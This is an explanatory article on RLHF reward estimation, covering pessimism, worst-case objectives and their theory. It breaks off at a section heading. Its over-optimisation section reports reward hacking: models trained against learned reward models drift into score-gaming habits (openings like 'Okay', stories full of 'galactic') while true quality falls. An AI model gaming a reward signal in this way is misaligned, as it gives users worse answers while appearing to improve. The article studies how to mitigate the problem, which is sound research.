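# Pessimistic and robust reward estimation in RLHF, and when it gives the same result as the standard pipeline

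## What does standard RLHF do with its reward estimate, and where can that go wrong?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It became widely known through ChatGPT, and for a while the name referred to most of the training that followed a model's initial training on text. RLHF is now one of three kinds of later training that Lambert (2025) lists in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The other two are instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where a program can check the result. RLHF covers what no program can check, such as tone or the quality of a story.

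The usual procedure starts from a model that already follows instructions, called the reference policy. A policy is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, given the prompt. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model, a function that gives every answer a score, to these picks. They then adjust the language model to make its answers score highly while keeping it close to the reference policy. Most of the theory treats this as a contextual bandit, in which one prompt arrives, the policy gives one complete answer, and that answer has one reward. The set of comparisons stays fixed during training.

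### From comparisons to a policy

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug, and the model can give three answers. Answer A is clear and correct. Answer B is vague but harmless. Answer C is long and confident, but it recommends bleach, which ruins wool. The reference policy gives A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time. (*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with the same probabilities but different rewards and data.) Let the true rewards, which nobody observes, be 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C.

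What people do observe is choices, and the Bradley-Terry model links the two. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y$ and $y'$, an annotator prefers $y$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward. So A beats B about 73% of the time, and C beats B about 27% of the time. The standard way to recover the rewards is maximum likelihood: choose the reward function $\hat r$ that makes the observed choices most probable, which means minimising

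$$-\sum_{i} \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x_i, y_i^{w}) - \hat r(x_i, y_i^{l})\big),$$

with $y^w$ the winner and $y^l$ the loser of each comparison. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, this is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out in their statistical survey.

Suppose the dataset has 1,000 comparisons of A with B, of which A won 731, and only five of C with B, of which C won four. The second result has a probability of only about 2%, but a dataset with thousands of prompts would contain many such cases. Maximum likelihood matches the observed win rates exactly, so it puts A above B by $\log(731/269) = 1.00$, which is right, and C above B by $\log 4 = 1.39$, which is badly wrong.

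The last step maximises the estimated reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate, and the KL coefficient β sets how much that matters. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

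$$\hat\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, collect the terms of the objective: it equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$, and only the second term depends on $\pi$, so the best choice is $\pi=\hat\pi$. Call $\hat\pi$ the plug-in policy, because it comes from plugging in the estimate as if it were the truth. Maximum likelihood followed by this maximisation is the standard pipeline.

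For the rug, with B's reward set to zero, the plug-in policy looks like this:

| β | A | B | C | KL from reference | Estimated reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| reference policy | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 0.67 |
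| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 2.19 | 1.26 | −0.32 |

As β falls, the estimated reward rises with every row of the table. The true reward also rises at first, because the model learns to prefer A to B. It then drops because of five of the 1,005 comparisons, and at β = 0.1 the model recommends bleach two times out of three.

### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 10 to the reward of all three answers would not change the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which depend only on reward differences, or the policy $\hat\pi$, because the extra factor in its formula cancels against $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues state in two lemmas that rewards that differ by a function of the prompt alone produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. The absolute level of a learned reward therefore has no meaning. This is harmless in the standard pipeline, but a method that looks for the "lowest" reward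 that fits the data could lower every reward without limit. Some robust methods avoid this problem by subtracting the reward of a fixed baseline policy.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the same cancellation. It writes the reward difference between two answers as the difference between their values of $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which depend on the policy's own probabilities. Developers can then train the policy directly on the comparisons with the logistic loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

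A more serious problem arises with answers that rarely appear in the data. If C had never appeared in a comparison, its reward would not be in the likelihood, so every value would fit equally well. If C had appeared once and won, the fit would keep improving as its reward went to infinity. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves a similar result for DPO and several related methods, showing that one comparison on a low-reward answer can lead them to a very poor policy even when the data cover the good answers well.

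A neural reward model generalizes across answers, so it will give C some finite score based on its similarity to other answers. Which similarities affect the score is largely an accident of training. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that 25 reward models with nearly the same accuracy on data like their training data diverged on other data. When two models that started from different pretraining runs scored 16 sampled answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time. Held-out accuracy is thus a weak guide to how a reward model will behave on other data. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) similarly found that reward models with similar accuracy led to policies of different quality.

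Coverage is the term for how well the data represent the answers that a policy would give. One definition, in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), takes the smallest constant $C$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right] \le C,$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of answers in the dataset. In the rug example A fills about half of the answer slots, so for a policy that always gives A the constant is about 2. C fills 5 slots out of 2,010, so for a policy that always gives C it is about 400. Single-policy coverage asks for a small constant for the optimal policy only. All-policy coverage asks for it for every candidate policy, and the rug data fail that test because of C.

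Standard RLHF optimises the policy towards answers with high estimated reward, and the estimate can be high only because of errors where the data provide poor coverage. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) makes this precise for rewards that are linear in known features. The maximum-likelihood estimate converges in the directions that the data cover. Yet for any dataset size, there are problems where picking the answer with the highest estimated reward gives a true reward at least 0.1 below the best possible, while a pessimistic version of maximum likelihood does well.

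### Two ways to score a policy

That result is stated in terms of true expected reward, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*]$. Much of the newer theory instead uses the regularised value, which is the true expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026), for instance, sets the goal of finding a policy whose regularised value is close to the best achievable.

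Expected reward and KL-regularised value can rank policies differently even when the reward is known perfectly. Take β = 0.5 and the true rewards for the rug. The policy with the highest regularised value gives A 88% of the time and B 12%, and scores 0.71. Always giving A has a higher true expected reward, 1 against 0.88, but the KL penalty lowers its score to 0.64. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) draws the same contrast, noting that the best policy is deterministic without the penalty, but near-deterministic policies are no longer candidates once it is added.

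So a proof that the plug-in policy does well in regularised value and a proof that it fails in true reward can both be correct. The right measure depends on the purpose of the KL term. If staying near the reference policy is valuable in itself, say because it preserves fluency and variety, regularised value is a reasonable goal. If the penalty is only meant to guard against a bad reward estimate, people care about true reward, and whether the penalty protects it is a separate question.

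### Over-optimisation in practice

In the table, the estimated reward rises while the true reward falls, which is called over-optimisation. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model does get better at the score it trains on, but the score is wrong. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI study of this with human judges, found that enough optimisation made the reward model's scores anti-correlated with people's actual preferences.

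Human labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true ("gold") reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They tracked the gold score while optimising against each proxy with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

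With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b'\log d),$$

where the constants depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-n the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$. The team chose that formula from runs with n up to 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it held. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, and adding one acted much like stopping earlier.

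Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers moving outside the range on which the proxy was trained, which is a failure of coverage. They showed that if the proxy differed from the gold reward only by independent, well-behaved noise, more optimisation would still raise the gold score, though by less than the proxy predicts. Not every imperfect proxy causes a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that is off by a constant causes no harm, and that other error patterns can give steady improvement or immediate decline. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the answers that the optimiser moves towards. The gold-model design also leaves out the gap between what annotators pick and what people want.

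Four years later the problem persists with much stronger models. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model against Bradley-Terry reward models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward kept rising over 200 training steps, but scores on an outside counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and scores on a writing benchmark went from 58.9 to 54.8. About 60% of counselling replies came to open with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic". Retraining the counselling reward model on the bad habits the team had found did not prevent the problem.

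More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, with $M$ comparisons and a KL distance of at most $K$. When the amount of data is the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 40%. In their simplified theoretical model, this limit holds however the comparisons are used, so a better reward estimate could prevent the fall after the peak but could not raise the limit.

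### Three responses, and what "reduces to the standard method" can mean

One response is to lower the reward wherever the data are thin, which is how *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes pessimism. In the rug example, subtracting one standard error from each estimated advantage over B lowers A from 1.00 to 0.93 and C from 1.39 to 0.27. A now has the highest estimate, and even at β = 0.1 the policy almost always gives it.

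Another approach is to optimise for the worst case. This means defining an uncertainty set $\mathcal R$ of reward functions that the data have not ruled out, then choosing the policy whose lowest value over that set is highest ($\max_\pi \min_{r\in\mathcal R}$). The same reward function must apply to the whole policy, so the worst case does not necessarily give every answer its own lowest possible score.

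Keeping the plug-in policy is also an option, despite the bleach example. At β = 0.5, it clearly improved on the reference policy. Robust methods need extra computation and someone to choose how pessimistic to be, and this extra work has no benefit if they produce the same policy.

Papers that say a robust method "reduces to" standard RLHF can mean quite different things by it:

- The policy is identical. Lowering the reward of A, B and C by 0.3 each is pessimistic on paper, but since only differences matter it leaves every probability as it was.
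- The procedure has the same two stages, a reward fit followed by KL-regularised maximisation, but the loss in the fit is different. The resulting policy can then differ a great deal from the plug-in policy. What carries over is the software and the training recipe.
- The statistical guarantee is the same. The policies may disagree on a given dataset, yet the number of comparisons that each method needs to come within a given distance of the best policy grows at the same rate. Such a guarantee holds for one measure of value and one coverage assumption, and it says little about an unlucky draw like the five comparisons of C.

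## What is a pessimistic reward estimate, and when does it beat the maximum-likelihood one?

The simplest pessimistic estimate is the lower end of a confidence interval. Suppose annotators have compared two answers to a new prompt, A and B, with a stock answer R. A beat R in 700 of 1,000 comparisons, and B beat R in 3 of 3. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of beating R equal the reward advantage over R. The maximum-likelihood estimate for B is infinite, so we add half a win and half a loss to each record, a common correction for small counts. With $w$ corrected wins and $l$ corrected losses, the estimated advantage is $\log(w/l)$ and its standard error is $\sqrt{1/w+1/l}$.

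| Answer | Record against R | Estimated advantage | Standard error | Lower end of 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 700 of 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| B | 3 of 3 | 1.95 | 1.51 | −1.02 |

The plug-in choice is B and the pessimistic choice is A. The pessimistic estimate also ranks B below R, whose advantage over itself is zero, although B has never lost to R. A narrower interval could also change the choice, since subtracting more than 0.76 standard errors is enough to put A ahead of B.

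B may still be the better choice. If every win rate for B was equally likely beforehand, then after three wins B is better than A with probability 76%. The case for A is stronger when there are many answers like B. Suppose the dataset has 100 answers that were each compared with R three times, and each really beats R only 30% of the time. There is a 94% chance that at least one of them won all three comparisons, and the plug-in rule would then prefer that answer to A.

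### Where the idea comes from

Researchers first worked this out for offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed record of actions and their rewards. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call the problem spurious correlation. Each action's estimated reward may be right on average, but the policy uses the same estimates to choose an action, so it tends to pick one whose reward is overestimated. If every action were worth zero, the chosen action's estimated value would be the largest of the estimation errors, which would often come from an action tried only once.

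Their remedy is to subtract a penalty that, with high probability, is at least as large as the error of every estimate. When rewards are linear in a feature vector $\phi$, the penalty is

$$\Gamma(x,a) = c\,\sqrt{\phi(x,a)^\top \Lambda^{-1}\phi(x,a)}, \qquad \Lambda = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top,$$

which is large when the record has few actions with similar features. Programs that can collect new data often add a term of this kind, so that they try unfamiliar actions and learn from them. With a fixed dataset there is nothing to learn from trying, so Jin and colleagues flip the sign. They prove that the resulting policy loses at most twice the penalty averaged over what the optimal policy would do. Poor coverage of other actions does not enter the bound. There is a cost, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in its survey of the field: the policy stays away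 from thinly covered regions even when the true value there is high.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, show that choosing the action with the highest average reward, without a penalty for uncertainty, can do badly. In their example, the best action always gives a reward of 1/2, and each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the dataset has only one trial of some bad action and that trial gave 1, the bad action has the highest average. They prove that for any dataset of at least 500 trials, there are problems where the best action makes up over 90% of the data but choosing the highest average has an expected loss of nearly 0.3. Choosing the highest lower confidence bound gives a loss that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ trials.

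Pessimism isn't always the best rule, even on data this favourable. Rashidinejad and colleagues found that when there is a single context and the best action makes up more than half of the data, picking the most common action gives a loss that falls exponentially in $N$. No setting of the lower-confidence-bound rule is optimal both on such data and on more mixed data. But with two or more contexts, the lower-confidence-bound rule is optimal up to logarithmic factors, however good or bad the data are.

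### The pessimistic estimator for linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues applied the idea to comparisons. They assume the reward is $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where the features $\phi$ are known and only the weights $\theta$ need estimating. In a language model, $\phi$ would typically be the output of the network with its last layer removed. For each comparison $i$, $z_i$ is the difference between the features of the two answers, and the data matrix is $\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i z_i z_i^\top$.

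The starting point is an error bound for the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; f \;=\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}, \qquad \|z\|_M=\sqrt{z^\top M z}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $B$ is a limit on the length of $\theta$, $C$ is a constant, and $\lambda$ is a small number that makes the matrix invertible. $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the slope of the logistic curve over the reward differences that the model allows. When two rewards are far apart, annotators nearly always agree, so each comparison carries little information about the size of the gap. Allowing larger differences therefore makes $\gamma$ smaller and the error bound worse.

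The norm on the left weights errors by the amount of data. An error counts heavily in a direction covered by thousands of comparisons and hardly at all in a direction covered by only one. So maximum likelihood can converge in this norm while its reward estimate for some answer stays badly wrong.

The uncertainty set consists of all $\theta$ within distance $f$ of $\hat\theta$ in this norm. That is an ellipsoid, narrow where the data are plentiful and long where they are thin. To score a policy $\pi$, take its average features over the prompts, subtract a fixed reference vector $v$, and find the lowest value over the ellipsoid. With $u=\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi(x))]-v$, the answer has a closed form:

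$$\min_\theta\; \theta^\top u \;=\; \hat\theta^\top u \;-\; f\,\sqrt{u^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}u}.$$

The formula comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. With $M=\Sigma+\lambda I$ and $\theta=\hat\theta+\Delta$, the inequality gives $\Delta^\top u = (M^{1/2}\Delta)^\top(M^{-1/2}u) \ge -f\,\|M^{-1/2}u\|$, and a $\Delta$ that points along $-M^{-1}u$ attains this limit. This derivation leaves out the separate limit $B$ on the length of $\theta$, so the formula can be slightly lower than the exact minimum. The pessimistic policy $\hat\pi$ is the one with the highest such score. Like the lower bounds for A and B, the formula is an estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty.

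The proof that this works is short. Let $J$ be the true value of a policy and $\hat J$ its pessimistic score, both relative to $v$. The loss of $\hat\pi$ compared with the optimal policy $\pi^*$ splits into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle part is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. The last part is at most zero whenever the true weights lie in the ellipsoid, since the lowest value over a set can't exceed the value at one of its members. That leaves the error at the optimal policy, which is at most $2f\,\|M^{-1/2}(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))]-v)\|$, so pessimism needs good coverage of only the optimal policy. For the plug-in policy, the last part would be its estimated value minus its true value, which can be large and positive because maximizing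 estimated reward favors actions whose reward is overestimated.

### Why the reference vector matters

Comparisons only give information about differences between feature vectors, so $\phi$ itself may point in a direction that the data don't cover. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and two answers, with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Every comparison has the feature difference $(0,1)$, up to sign, so $\Sigma$ has a one in the second diagonal position and zeros elsewhere. If $v=0$, the uncertainty norm of the answer $(1,1)$ is $\sqrt{1/\lambda+1/(1+\lambda)}$, which goes to infinity as $\lambda$ goes to zero. If $v=(1,0)$, subtracting it from $(1,1)$ leaves $(0,1)$, and the norm is at most 1 however small $\lambda$ is.

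With $v=0$, the guarantee is useless and the method is no longer pessimistic in any useful sense. At $\lambda=0.0001$, the two answers have norms of 100.005 and 100. The penalties are large but nearly equal, so they cancel when the answers are compared, and the method almost always makes the plug-in choice. With $v=(1,0)$, the norms are 1 and 0, and the method picks the answer $(1,1)$ only if that answer's estimated advantage exceeds the penalty.

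Subtracting $v$ never changes which policy is best for a given $\theta$, but it can change the pessimistic choice because $v$ appears inside the norm. The opening example used R as the reference. If B were the reference instead, B's advantage over itself would be zero with no uncertainty, and A's advantage over B would be −1.10 with a lower bound of about −4.07. The pessimistic rule would then choose B. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$, which would be R here.

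### A case where more data never helps the plug-in policy

The separation theorem of Zhu and colleagues uses a single prompt and four answers. The true weights on the two features that matter are −1 and 0.1.

| Answer | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a_1$ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | $n-1$ with $a_2$ |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0) | −1 | $n-1$ with $a_1$, one with $a_3$ |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0) | 0 | one with $a_2$ |
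| $a_4$ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

The best answer, $a_4$, never appears in a comparison, yet the data cover it well because its advantage over $a_3$ is the weight on the second feature, which is also the advantage of $a_1$ over $a_2$. The estimate of the first feature's weight depends on a single comparison between $a_2$ and $a_3$. The worse answer, $a_2$, wins that comparison with probability $\sigma(-1)\approx 0.27$. When it does, the estimated first weight is positive, and the plug-in policy picks $a_1$ or $a_2$, for a loss of at least 1.

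The proof multiplies a probability of 0.26, a factor of 0.5 for a side condition on the other comparisons, and a loss of 1. The product is 0.13, which is enough to establish the theorem's bound of 0.1. For large $n$, the actual expected loss is about 0.27.

Pessimism works well here. With $a_3$ as the reference, $v=0$ and $a_3$ has a score of zero. Whenever the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the scores of $a_1$ and $a_2$ are no higher than their true rewards, which are negative, so the method chooses neither. It returns $a_3$ at first, at a loss of only 0.1, and switches to $a_4$ once the data show that the second weight is positive, which takes about 1,500 comparisons with an ordinary 95% interval. The theorem bounds the loss by a constant times $\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

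The result depends on the dataset keeping exactly one comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$ however large $n$ becomes. If even 1% of the comparisons were of this pair, the estimated first weight would approach −1 and the plug-in policy would eventually choose $a_4$. The theorem is therefore about datasets that still cover some comparisons poorly however large they grow. This is plausible for language models, since the number of possible answers is far larger than any dataset.

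The plug-in policy in the theorem also has no KL penalty, so it puts all its probability on the answer with the highest estimated reward. Plug-in policies with a KL penalty have their own guarantees. The theorem therefore proves that maximum likelihood followed by pure reward maximisation can fail, but not that standard RLHF, which includes a KL penalty, fails.

### When pessimism is the better bet

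*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) puts bounds for the two rules side by side. If $\varepsilon_n$ is the error of the reward estimate on data like the training data, then

$$\text{loss of plug-in} \le 2\,\varepsilon_n\sqrt{C_{\text{all}}-1}, \qquad \text{loss of pessimistic} \le 2\,\varepsilon_n\sqrt{C_{\text{opt}}-1},$$

where $C_{\text{opt}}$ is a constant for single-policy coverage and $C_{\text{all}}$ one for all-policy coverage. The gap between the bounds is large when the data cover a good answer well and some bad answers hardly at all. The rug dataset was like this.

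No method can do much better than pessimism on problems with good coverage of the optimal policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the uncertainty norm of the optimal policy is at most $\Lambda$, then every method has a loss of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem, which matches the upper bound for pessimism up to a constant. In the hard problems, each prompt has one answer with many comparisons and another with few. The second answer is either slightly better or slightly worse than the first, and there are too few comparisons to tell which.

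This optimality depends on which problems one considers. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, fix the number of observations of each action and let any action be the best one, including those with hardly any data. (Their setting has directly observed rewards, not comparisons.) They consider rules that pick the action with the highest

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

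where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average reward of action $i$ and $n_i$ its number of observations. A negative $\alpha$ is pessimistic, zero is the plug-in rule, and a positive $\alpha$ is optimistic. For any $\alpha$ in a suitable range around zero, the worst-case loss is the best possible up to a logarithmic factor. Even optimism, which favours actions because little is known about them, passes this test.

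These results are consistent because considering only problems with a well-covered optimal policy excludes the cases where pessimism does worst, which are those where the best action is rare in the data. Xiao and colleagues ran simulations with 100 actions. Pessimism did best when the data had many observations of the best or tenth-best action and few of the rest. Optimism did best when the data had few observations of the good actions and many of the bad ones. They also prove that no rule can come within a constant factor of the best rule on every problem.

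Their argument for pessimism rests on how often each rule has the better loss bound. Suppose a random subset of actions has unlimited data and the others have one observation each. With two actions, pessimism and optimism each have the better bound equally often. With ten actions, five of them well observed, pessimism has the better bound in more than 99% of cases, because optimism does better only when the well-observed actions are exactly the five worst. The comparison with the plug-in rule gives a similar result. For language models, assuming a random subset probably understates the advantage of pessimism, since developers usually collect comparisons between answers from an already decent model. If every action has the same number of observations, all these rules make the same choice.

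### Beyond linear rewards

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, remove the assumption of linear rewards. Their method, FREEHAND, starts from any class of reward functions that contains the true one. It fits the maximum-likelihood reward $\hat r$, and then keeps every reward function that explains the data almost as well:

$$\mathcal R = \Big\{ r : \sum_i \log P_r(o_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i \log P_{\hat r}(o_i) - \zeta \Big\},$$

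where $o_i$ is the result of comparison $i$ and the slack $\zeta$ grows with the size of the class. The policy then solves a maximin problem relative to a baseline policy $\mu$:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\; \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r]\big).$$

The baseline serves the same purpose as $v$. The baseline policy scores zero under every reward function, so the best worst-case score can't be below zero. If the true reward is in the set, the learned policy is therefore guaranteed to be at least as good as the baseline. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution that produced one of the two answers in each comparison as the baseline, so that this guarantee keeps training from making the model worse than the source of its data.

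How much the policy improves depends on a coverage coefficient. Each reward function in the class has an error on the gap between the target policy and the baseline, and a root-mean-square error on the pairs in the dataset. The coefficient is the largest ratio of the first error to the second. The loss relative to the target policy is at most a constant times this coefficient times $\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)/n}$, where $\mathcal N$ measures the effective number of functions in the class. For linear rewards, $\log\mathcal N$ is roughly $d$, and the bound matches that of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

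Zhan and colleagues also show that the data must cover whole answers. If the data cover each of ten steps with a constant of 2, the constant for the whole sequence can be $2^{10}$, or 1,024. When annotators judge only complete sequences, coverage of the separate steps is not enough, because for some problems every method's loss stays above a fixed level no matter how many comparisons it gets. Data that cover typical words and phrases well may therefore still cover long answers poorly.

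For comparisons of single actions within a longer task, the algorithm drops pessimism and picks the action with the highest estimate. Its guarantee requires stronger conditions. One of the two actions in each comparison must come from a distribution that covers every possible action, and near-ties between the best action and the others must be rare.

### Comparisons as a graph

When every answer has its own separate reward, the data matrix $\Sigma$ describes a graph. Each answer to a prompt is a point, and the edge between answers $i$ and $j$ has weight $N_{ij}$, the number of times they were compared. The graph Laplacian is the matrix $L$ with $r^\top L r=\sum_{i<j}N_{ij}(r_i-r_j)^2$, and $\Sigma=L/n$. Uncertainty about a reward difference then behaves like electrical resistance, with comparisons as the wires. More comparisons between two answers lower the resistance, and resistances add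 along a chain of comparisons. In the opening example, the resistance is 0.001 between A and R and 0.333 between B and R. A and B were never compared directly, so the resistance between them is the sum, 0.334.

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, build an uncertainty set from this graph. They fix the overall level by making the rewards of all answers to a prompt sum to zero. If the graph is connected, the true rewards lie with high probability in an ellipsoid of squared radius $\rho$ around the estimate. Each answer $a$ then has an interval of half-width

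$$\kappa(a)=\sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{(L^{\dagger})_{aa}},$$

where $L^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of $L$. Because they treat the intervals as separate, the worst case gives every answer its lowest value at once. This is more pessimistic than the ellipsoid, but it makes the solution very simple:

$$\pi_{\text{robust}}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{(\hat r(a)-\kappa(a))/\beta} \;\propto\; \hat\pi(a)\,e^{-\kappa(a)/\beta}.$$

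The robust policy is the plug-in policy with each probability multiplied by $e^{-\kappa/\beta}$ and rescaled. In principle, a developer can make this adjustment to a finished DPO model without retraining.

When rewards are measured relative to the average of all three answers, A's reward is uncertain mainly because B is part of that average. The penalties are $0.19\sqrt\rho$ for both A and R, and $0.39\sqrt\rho$ for B. With R as the baseline, they would be $0.03\sqrt\rho$ for A and $0.58\sqrt\rho$ for B. Using the estimates from the opening table, A overtakes B only when $\sqrt\rho$ exceeds about 5.7, compared with 2.0 when R is the baseline.

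The experiments give modest support. In a grid world with safe and risky actions, uneven comparison data and twice the usual randomness, the robust policy earned a return of 0.609 against 0.570 for DPO, with 73% fewer constraint violations. Ahmed and colleagues also reweighted a language model with half a billion parameters, basing the penalty on the model's probability margin between two answers instead of a comparison graph. Preference accuracy stayed at 58%, with a confidence interval from 48% to 67%, but the test was too small to rule out a gain. The average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers rose from 22.0 to 23.1, which doesn't by itself show that the answers improved.

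A graph for each prompt also doesn't suit most language-model data. A typical prompt has only one or a few comparisons, and the trained model will usually write an answer that isn't in the graph. The reward estimate therefore has to generalise across answers, which again means using features and neural networks.

### What is hard with neural networks

The calculation is manageable when the features are fixed. A reward model with 4,096 features in its last layer needs a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which can be inverted once and used for every policy. But developers usually train the earlier layers as well, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. The features then depend on the comparisons, so the error bound no longer applies. An answer unlike anything in the data can also have last-layer features similar to those of answers in the data, and its penalty will then be too small.

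Without fixed features, the worst case has no closed form. The set $\mathcal R$ would contain every network that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, and each change to the policy would require searching that set again. Zhan and colleagues say their maximin step is computationally hard in general. They suggest replacing the limit on the likelihood with a penalty term, which makes the method feasible in practice.

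Even the linear version is hard to optimise, because its penalty depends on the policy's average features over all prompts, so the best answer to one prompt depends on the answers to the others. *Pointwise or Pairwise* lists similar obstacles for its own pessimistic rule, which requires the error level of the reward estimate, the coverage of every policy under consideration and an average over the prompt distribution. Zhu and colleagues point to heuristics from offline reinforcement learning as substitutes, and many developers use the disagreement among several reward models instead.

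The size of the penalty is also a problem. If rewards can differ by 5, then $1/\gamma$ is about 150, and the ellipsoid the theory calls for would be too large to be useful with realistic amounts of data. In practice someone has to choose the multiplier, and neither extreme is useful. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that their rule becomes the plug-in rule as the multiplier goes to zero, and picks the most common action regardless of reward as the multiplier goes to infinity. In the opening example, with R as the reference, the pessimistic choice is B when the multiplier is below 0.76 standard errors, A from there up to about 12.3, and R beyond that.

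## When can a worst-case objective be solved by fitting a reward first and a policy second?

Zhan and colleagues suggested a penalised form of their maximin problem but gave no bound on how much data it needs. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proves such a bound for a version with a KL term. It also shows that, under certain conditions, developers can fit a single reward function, with one extra term in the loss, and then run the usual KL-regularised training on it. They then don't have to search for a new worst-case reward after every change to the policy.

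### From maximin to two stages

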